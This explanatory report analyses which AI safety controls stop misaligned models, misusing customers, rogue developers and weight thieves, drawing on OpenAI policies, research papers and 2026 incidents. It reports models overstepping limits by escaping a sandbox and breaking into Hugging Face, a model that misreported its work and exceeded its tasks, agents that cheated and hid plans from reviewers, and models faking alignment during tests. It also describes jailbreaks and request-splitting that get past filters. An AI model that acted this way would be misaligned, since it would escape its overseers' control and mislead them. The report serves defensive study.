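# Which AI controls stop which adversaries: misaligned models, misusing customers, rogue developers and weight thieves

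## Who are the four adversaries, and what are the four families of controls?

A control is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, such as breaking into other people's computers or helping a terrorist grow a pathogen. Companies that build advanced AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, run software that monitors what they do, and cut them off from the internet. Researchers have also proposed building rules into the chips that models run on.

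Whether a control works depends on who might cause the harm. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may stop a customer but do nothing about someone who has a copy of the model and can retrain it. Four adversaries matter most: a model with aims of its own, a customer who wants help with harm, a developer who acts against its regulators, and a thief who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

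### The four adversaries

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models got out through an internal service that supplies software packages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also used the service to pass notes between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) recounts the episode.

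A **misaligned model** acts on its own to pursue goals that its developer and users did not intend. It can reach whatever the developer has connected it to. During training, that may be a closed set of machines, but once OpenAI's employees use a model at work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The model has no authority to switch off any control, so it has to find a way around. But a model with access to source code may also have access to the code of its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harm, lists sabotage of safeguards among the risks OpenAI studies.

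The next adversary is the **misusing customer**, a person who reaches the model through the developer's service and wants its help in causing harm. For example, a man with an ordinary account who is trying to grow a dangerous bacterium might ask the model why one step keeps failing. He can only send requests and read the answers, so he can't switch off any controls. But he can reword a request until the model answers (a jailbreak), or open a new account after a ban. Other customers want to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI has seen more attempts at misuse by groups that want to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

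A **rogue developer** builds or runs a model and hides from, misleads or defies its regulators. For example, a company might declare one training run and carry out a larger one in a data centre it has told nobody about. Its motive may be ordinary, such as money or a lead over a rival. Because it has the weights, the logs and the monitoring software, it can switch off every control that it runs itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a less serious case. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These allegations describe carelessness, which does not by itself make a developer rogue.

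Finally, suppose a file containing a model's weights leaves a developer's servers, and a group abroad loads it onto rented machines. The group is a **weight thief**, an actor who holds a copy of the weights without the developer's consent. It may want the model for crime, for espionage or to save the cost of training one. It does not have the developer's computing power. The developer's monitors and network barriers stay on its own servers, so the thief doesn't need to switch them off. The effects of the developer's training remain in the weights, but the thief can change them with further training.

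An insider is a person with authorised access inside the developer who acts against the developer's own rules. Insiders can be involved in more than one of these threats. For example, an engineer who copies out the weights is a weight thief, while one who quietly loosens a filter for a friend helps a misusing customer.

### The four families of controls

Controls that act at the same point form a family.

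In **training-time alignment**, the developer uses training to shape how the model tends to behave, including which requests it refuses. These tendencies become part of the model's weights.

**Runtime monitoring** uses software, often a second AI model, to check a model while it runs. The software reads the requests, outputs, actions and chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. Filters that block requests or answers also belong in this family, because they read the same material at the same time.

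**Sandboxing** controls the environment the model runs in. The developer restricts the model's permissions, files and network connections to limit the damage a harmful decision can do.

**Hardware-enabled compute governance** uses hardware features in the chips or the data centre to report, verify or limit how people use computing power. One such feature is attestation, a signed statement from a chip that proves what hardware and software are running.

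Some familiar precautions fit none of these four families, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account and protecting the weights with ordinary computer security. Developers include both in their own schemes.

### How OpenAI matches safeguards to threats

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route.

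For a model at one of these levels, OpenAI first works out how the harm could occur in the planned release, then picks safeguards for each route. At this point it separates two threats, "a malicious user" and "a misaligned model", and lists the claims it might try to establish for each. OpenAI does not use the family names in the last column below.

| Threat | Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Family |
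|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users cannot draw out the dangerous ability, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Mostly training-time alignment |
| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | Automated and human monitors stop or catch users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Runtime monitoring |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it for severe harm | None |
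| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | None (a test result) |
| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | Training-time alignment |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out the routes to severe harm | Training-time alignment |
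| Misaligned model | Reliable and robust system oversight | AI and human overseers detect and prevent harmful actions and attacks on the safeguards | Runtime monitoring |
| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the permissions and output channels that the harm would take | Sandboxing |

OpenAI lists sandboxing only as a control against the model, and vetting people only as a control against the user. It doesn't list hardware-enabled compute governance against either. The two groups of controls overlap somewhat, because OpenAI notes that robustness and usage monitoring can also limit what a misaligned model does with its own abilities or another model's. Security controls, which cover theft of the weights, are in a separate appendix.

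The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on the dangerous ability. High biological ability requires safeguards against misuse before an outside release. High cyber ability requires the same safeguards, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. For High self-improvement, OpenAI specifies only security controls.

Misalignment and misuse are worth treating as separate threats because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle some approaches to alignment would not. "Instruction alignment" in OpenAI's list is an example of the problem. A model that reliably does what its user asks is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to build a weapon,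 unless its other instructions forbid helping.

### The announced rewrite, and the four layers of November 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided that version 2 was not enough. In a post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and promised to "evolve" it. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

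No new version appears to have come out by late November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The EconoTimes page for *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for both the biological and chemical category and self-improvement. These ratings use version 2's categories and levels.

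The delay matters because version 2 sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It only commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has specified one. OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time on 1 September. It described the model's safeguards in a post, *Path to Astra*, but did not publish a revised framework alongside it.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, sorts the company's safeguards by layer instead of by threat. 日本時事新聞 describes four layers. Alignment makes the model behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing restrict the files, tools and networks it can touch. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring and response looks for abnormal behaviour, investigates it and intervenes if necessary. Since blocking and monitoring both count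 as runtime monitoring, the four layers cover only three of the four families of controls, and hardware is again the missing one.

In this scheme, the adversaries OpenAI guards against depend on the stage. During research there are no outside customers, but the model's alignment is still uncertain, so OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring to contain it. When employees begin to use the model outside the sandbox, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, blocking filters and monitoring. Public release brings in customers, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI then adds investigations after the fact, in which AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for cyber misuse, biological misuse, distillation and misbehaviour by the model itself.

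The one substantive difference between the two documents is that under version 2, OpenAI would accept "one or more" of the listed claims as an answer to each route to harm. Restricted permissions alone could therefore, in principle, have answered the threat of a misaligned model. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

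### The developer as defender

Google DeepMind draws much the same line between user and model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *Risk Areas*, a summary site for the paper, identifies an adversary in two of them. In misuse "the user is an adversary", and in misalignment "the AI is an adversary". Mistakes have no adversary, because the system does not know that its outputs will do harm, and standard safety engineering such as testing and redundancy can deal with them. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

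Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors through security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards in the model. OpenAI, by contrast, treats security as a separate category. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Better oversight and more robust training should produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access control should limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

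The summary site defines misuse as harm that a user instructs the system to cause "against the intent of the developer", and misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Harm that the developer intends therefore fits neither definition.

OpenAI's documents have the same gap. The Preparedness Framework covers malicious actors "either internal or external", but the internal ones are insiders who act against the company. It contains nothing meant to stop another developer from releasing a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If that happens, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

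Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives the new list of risks in the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave: third-party manipulation, failures that originate with the model, and harmful "user or developer instructions". "Developer" there means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model, so it refers to a customer, not a rogue developer in this report's sense.

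A company's safety policy is unlikely to treat the company itself as an adversary, which is less a fault in these documents than a limit on what they can show. Pressure on the developer has to come from outside these policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, notes that developers' policies also commonly promise some external oversight.

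### How much is enough?

A developer that is its own defender also decides when the defence is good enough. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague". A sufficient reduction in risk is enough by definition, however dangerous the model, so the phrase doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be.

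The same critic thinks version 2 is better organised than the previous version, which had only one sentence on misalignment, but that some of the evidence OpenAI would accept of safety against a misaligned model is too weak. Much of that evidence comes from testing the model's behaviour, and a model that took a catastrophic action only very rarely could pass every such test and still take the action after release.

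Before a release, OpenAI's staff must compile a Safeguards Report. The report should identify how severe harm could occur and match each route to the safeguards and security controls that address it. It should also describe how well those safeguards work, assess the remaining risk, and state any notable limitations of the information. Under OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards, each safeguard should also have a method of measurement and a threshold to meet.

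That answers part of the complaint, since a report built this way would have to state which threat each safeguard addresses. It does not settle the level of assurance, because OpenAI sets the thresholds case by case and its internal Safety Advisory Group judges the result. Company leadership then decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards for a model beyond the High threshold, though it may redact or summarise that information. The critic had asked for a simpler statement of which threats and actors OpenAI plans to withstand and which it does not.

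## When does a control stop a given adversary?

A lock keeps out a burglar but not a landlord with a spare key. The same is true of AI safeguards. The test used in the rest of this report is the report's own analysis, and it has three conditions. A control can stop an adversary only if:

1. the adversary has to pass through it to do the harm;
2. the adversary cannot remove or alter it; and
3. whoever operates it wants it to work.

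If any of these three conditions fails, the control's results in the developer's trials don't matter. Even if all three hold, the control can still miss things, so the developer has to measure separately how often it works.

Computer security has a similar standard for the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a computer's files and other resources. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the US standards agency NIST's requirement that the mechanism be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". "Always invoked" and "tamperproof" correspond to conditions 1 and 2. The limit on size lets people check that the mechanism works. The requirement does not mention the operator's motives, presumably because NIST wrote it for organisations protecting their own systems. In AI, the developer runs most of the controls and may itself be the adversary,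 so its motives need a separate condition.

### Passing through the control: a bank vault

Just after Christmas 2025, thieves robbed a savings bank in the German city of Gelsenkirchen. According to News' *Gelsenkirchen Bank Hit* (2026), they apparently came in from the parking garage next door, through an emergency exit that they had probably tampered with. They drilled a 40-centimetre hole through the vault wall from an archive room in the basement, so the strength of the vault's door didn't matter, and emptied more than 3,000 safe deposit boxes.

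When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they also went around a barrier, using the software package service. To check condition 1, a developer therefore has to list every route to the harm, including routes it never intended to create.

### Removing or altering the control: a tachograph

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel, so that inspectors can catch drivers who skip their rest. The law requires one, but it sits in the driver's cab, within his reach. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that a small minority of drivers still tampered with digital tachographs, which were supposed to end the practice. One method was to use a magnet to disrupt the signal into the unit and hide some of the hours.

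Since June 2019, new vehicles covered by the EU's driving-time rules have had to carry a smart tachograph. The European Commission's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) explains that the device uses a satellite signal as a second source of data on the vehicle's motion. A magnet on the sensor should therefore make the two sources conflict. The device also has better seals and can transmit warnings to roadside inspectors, including the time of the latest attempted security breach.

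These features make tampering harder to do and easier to notice, though probably not impossible. How fully a control meets Condition 2 therefore depends on the adversary's skill and access. Unlike a customer, for example, a weight thief can edit a model's weights.

### Wanting the control to work: an audit

A company that audits itself has a reason to give itself a pass, and letting it choose and pay an outside auditor is not much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit. Audits often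 cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers changed who the auditors answered to at a random half of the plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency rechecked some of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the plants cut their pollution.

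Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so the improvement came from the new arrangements rather than from better auditors. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Condition 3 matters even when the AI developer isn't rogue. A filter that blocks too many innocent requests will annoy paying customers, so a well-meaning developer has a reason to set it loosely. A rogue developer is the extreme case, because it might not want the filter to work at all.

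### When does adding layers help?

Even a control that meets all three conditions will sometimes fail, so engineers combine several controls, an approach they call defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which says the layers should be independent and redundant so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust. The same paper gives the example of a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up disabled two more, but the fourth still worked.

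The bomb also shows that layers can fail together, since a single event disabled two of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

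An extra layer therefore helps to the extent that it catches what the others miss. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances than existing techniques do, even if it fails more often.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, for illustration only. Suppose that customers send a developer's model 1,000 requests for help with something harmful. The developer has three layers of protection:

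- The model's trained refusals stop 90% of the requests, so 100 get through.
- A filter stops 80% of those, which leaves 20.
- A review of customers' accounts stops 70% of those, which leaves 6.

So 0.6% of the requests succeed. As a calculation, that is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006.

Now suppose the developer got its 80% figure by testing the filter on ordinary harmful requests. The requests that reach the filter in practice are unusual because they have already got past the model. If half of them also get past the filter, 50 get through instead of 20, and 15 of those get past the account review. The success rate rises to 1.5%, although no layer has changed.

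| Adversary | Past refusal | Past filter | Past account review | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, filter stops 80% of what it receives | 100 | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Customer, filter stops only 50% | 100 | 50 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Weight thief, model unchanged | 100 | No filter | No review | 10% |
| Weight thief, refusals removed | 1,000 | No filter | No review | 100% |

If a weight thief makes the same 1,000 requests on his own machines, the model's refusals are the only control he faces, so 10% of the requests succeed. Once he retrains the model to remove the refusals, all 1,000 succeed.

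These are rates per request, and a determined customer will send more than one. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. At 1.5%, that chance is about 78%. The developer can lower these cumulative chances by closing the account early.

### Why do safeguards fail together?

The same trick may get past several controls. A customer can get around a model's refusals and some filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. Spreading the steps over several accounts can also get around some filters, and would probably make account review harder. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists splitting as a weakness of both refusal training and filters that rely on a prompted language model.

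Similar models may also have similar blind spots. The Forum notes that such a filter can be another copy of the model it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of one program, written by five AI coding agents using 23 different models, and found that the versions' failures overlapped substantially. The paper also cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If that holds for safety monitoring, a more capable monitor from the same developer may be less independent of the model it watches.

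Training methods can also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that the model learns early on to fake the right goals. Such a model could remain unchanged by all three kinds of training, because each rewards behaviour that the model can fake.

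Other combinations did better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers read and adjust a model's internal activity. Together, they left only one of the seven conditions uncovered: a model that behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. They left monitoring and governance out of the comparison, but think both are promising additions because they work so differently from training.

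Sometimes a layer fails because it relies on another one. Early on the first morning of the Gelsenkirchen robbery, the bank's fire alarm went off. The state's interior minister later said the alarm had come from the vault. Firefighters and police came, but the doors were locked and nothing looked wrong from outside, so they treated it as a false alarm. The police also could not legally search the building without a warrant. According to the bank's records, the thieves opened the first box almost five hours after the alarm.

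Hallam's news report *Germany* (2026) quotes the head of the bank as saying that the thieves had evaded "multiple independent security mechanisms". When Hallam wrote, it was still unclear how they got past the other alarms. The response to the fire alarm, at least, depended on the doors, because the responders took the locked doors as a sign that nobody had broken in.

Finally, one party may operate several layers, as the developer does with all three in the worked example. This matters little when the adversary is a customer, but a rogue developer could disable all three, and a weight thief escapes both the filter and the reviews. A misaligned model that gained control of the developer's servers might be able to disable several layers at once.

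Layers run by one party all fail against an adversary who controls that party or gets out of its reach. A fourth filter on the developer's servers would not change the weight thief's success rate. Against a rogue developer, someone else has to control at least one layer, as when the researchers in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the plants.

### Fitting the layers to the adversary, and testing them together

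The Frontier Model Forum says its members start choosing and testing safeguards by working out who might cause harm and what skills and resources those people have. This helps them predict which safeguards an attacker could get around and where they need stronger ones. Their choice of safeguards also depends on how they release the model, what they can afford and how much remaining risk they will accept.

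The Forum sees some room for trade-offs, such as restricting access less when a model has stronger alignment training. Whether such a trade is reasonable could depend on the adversary. If a developer improved the model's refusals and stopped reviewing accounts, a customer might be no more likely to succeed at misuse, but the developer would have less protection against anything that defeats refusals.

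The Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which component is weak, and combined tests can reveal problems that arise even when each component works properly on its own. In the worked example, the filter would stop 80% of requests when tested by itself, but only half of those that get past the refusals.

The developer's own staff know the system well and can run these tests, but the Forum warns that their organisation's biases may give them blind spots. Outside specialists and paid bug hunters can look for what the staff missed. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, sometimes including the weights, so that the tests are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

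Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use the results to estimate the remaining risk. They combine data on the effort needed to get around the safeguards with experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are, how capable they are and how long they would keep trying. This method comes close to addressing which adversary each layer can stop.

The Forum's report covers safeguards in the model and the system around it, but not the developer's wider security, governance and safety culture. The testing it describes therefore deals mainly with conditions 1 and 2. These tests can show that a filter works at the time, but not whether the developer will keep it switched on.

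## Whom does training-time alignment stop?

Training acts before any other control. A model without harmful aims doesn't need to be contained, and when a model refuses a harmful request, there is nothing for a filter to block. How far a developer can rely on training depends on what the model has learned and on who trains it next.

### How do developers train a model to behave?

A language model is first trained on a vast amount of writing to predict text, so it can continue a ransom note as well as a recipe. Developers then use several methods, usually together, to make some kinds of answer more likely than others.

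Alignment training normally starts with demonstrations. People, or another AI model, write good answers to sample requests, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. If the answers include refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse such requests.

Imitation depends heavily on the samples, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be people who compare answers or an AI model that applies written principles. The score usually depends only on the answer, so training can strengthen whatever produced a good answer, including a bad reason.

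Developers can also train a model on a document that describes how it should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), sets a few hard rules for everyone and many defaults that customers can change. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user with a bomb, but a user can generally override the default against insulting him. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), favours "good values and judgment" over strict rules.

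Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put the methods together on a small scale. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The original model had no such taste in cheeses or countries, so those two rules made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They then trained the model in three steps:

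1. A Claude model wrote documents that described the rules in various settings, and the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on them.
2. Another Claude model wrote questions to which one of the rules applied. gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in front of it. The researchers kept the answers that followed the constitution and trained the model to give them without seeing the document.
3. The model answered further questions, a third Claude model checked each answer against the constitution, and reinforcement learning made the approved kind more likely.

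Afterwards the model almost always picked a listed cheese and an American company, and it scored close to the original on science questions and following instructions. The researchers did not score the chain of thought, because earlier work had found that training against a reasoning monitor teaches models to hide their intentions.

### Refusing harmful requests and having no harmful aims

Developers want this training to make the model refuse to help people cause harm and to leave it with no harmful aims of its own. A model may meet the first goal without the second, just as a pharmacist may refuse to hand over opioids without a prescription and still steal them.

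An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did not refuse harmful requests, though it showed no obvious aims of its own. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes a tester who found that the model did its best to satisfy any request, however heinous. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

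Conversely, training can improve a model's refusals without improving the behaviour closer to its own aims. Khursheed and colleagues' model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, either before or after the constitution training, and the training reduced its harmful answers to disguised versions of the same requests. The researchers also tested whether models took harmful actions when acting as agents. They had written three versions of the constitution, which gave different reasons for the same rules. Models trained on two of the versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model did, and those trained on the third did so about as often.

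### Can training remove harmful aims?

Alignment training, if it works, prevents a model from becoming an adversary, rather than blocking one that is already misaligned.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI agents could do this work by themselves on ten known failures. Deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) come closest to harmful aims. Others, such as hallucination and social bias, are faults a model could have without having any aims.

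For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its score on three to five benchmarks and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own data.

The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

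(score − baseline) ÷ (best possible score − baseline)

If the untrained model scored 60, the trained one 80 and a perfect one 100, the result would be 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would therefore get 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 0.33. This pushed the agents towards methods that worked on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

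For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the untrained models in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. On each of the seven failures these researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the humans could not see a result and revise their idea, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck.

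In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's data seems to have been designed to improve Petri scores, so this comparison probably favors the version trained on it.

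The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by re-running an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final check for cheating, so the true figure could be higher if it failed to recognize some kinds of cheating in both roles.

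The main limit is that all ten failures already had benchmarks. Much of the rest of alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if no AI sabotages this work, its results could look compelling and contain critical errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger, so the two papers are compatible. Neither shows how much of the risk from a misaligned model will come from failures that developers already know how to measure.

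### Does the improvement last?

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Other studies have found mixed results. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which the effects of anti-scheming training weakened only slightly after later training for capabilities, but they also cite studies in which later capabilities training wiped out earlier gains. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning rapidly erases behaviour added by fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in a model's initial training is far more robust.

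A developer can do the damage by accident. Khursheed and colleagues gave their models coding tasks in which cheating earned a reward, as can happen when a developer writes a careless test. They then measured cheating on different tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, although one of their five rules forbade gaming an evaluation. Monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

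### Why is good behaviour in tests weak evidence about aims?

A model may behave well in a test because it has no harmful aims, or because it has them and expects to do better by waiting. How much evaluators can learn from the test therefore depends on how often a model with harmful aims would fail it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has harmful aims, and tests the model for them. Suppose also that a model without harmful aims passes 99% of the time, while a model with them passes 95% of the time because it behaves well when people are watching. A pass would lower the chance of harmful aims only from 10% to 9.6%. If a model with harmful aims passed a harder test just 20% of the time, passing that test would lower the chance to 2.2%. Repeating the first test would add little if the model recognised it each time.

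This problem can arise even when a model isn't plotting. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it trains can also give the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

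Training can also make a test less informative. If a model learns to recognise tests and behaves well only during them, its score improves while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if the researchers can measure that awareness.

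Bad behaviour in a test is more informative, though it can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks before OpenAI released it. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model planted malicious code in other people's software without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, so the test came close to isolating the effect of the model's training. AISI cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it knew the targets were simulated.

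### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

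Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", meaning stopping before a task is complete. An agent that pushes through obstacles gets more done, but some obstacles are intentional. Jain described the balance as difficult to find.

The episode is evidence for testing models rather than relying on their training. OpenAI's alignment training produced a model that the company would not release, and its tests caught the problem because the model misbehaved openly enough for testers to see. A model that hid its aims might have passed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, using reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If that reward depends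 on the same tests, a good score on them will be weaker evidence of alignment than it was before.

On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document and that it was exploring new training methods, CNA reports.

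OpenAI had tried to measure that gap in March. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of AI models and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The top score went to the model that did the grading, which may have favoured answers like its own. The conversations were also simple, everyday ones with no attempt to trick the model, and a badly formatted poem lowered the score as much as a dangerous answer. The results show that training has brought models closer to the document in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence about misaligned models or determined customers.

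### What do refusals achieve against a misusing customer?

Refusal training does well on two of the three conditions against a customer. Every request goes through the model, and a developer usually wants the refusals to work. The customer can't edit the weights directly, although some developers let customers fine-tune a model through their own service. Guest and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning can undo a model's alignment too. The developer can still impose safeguards on it, because it keeps control of the weights.

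Refusals work best against people who ask plainly and give up when refused. In Khursheed and colleagues' tests, the original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to plainly worded requests, but it gave harmful answers to 8% of the same requests when they were disguised in one simple way. Refusals therefore stop a great deal of casual misuse, but they are less reliable against a customer who knows about jailbreaks and can try many times.

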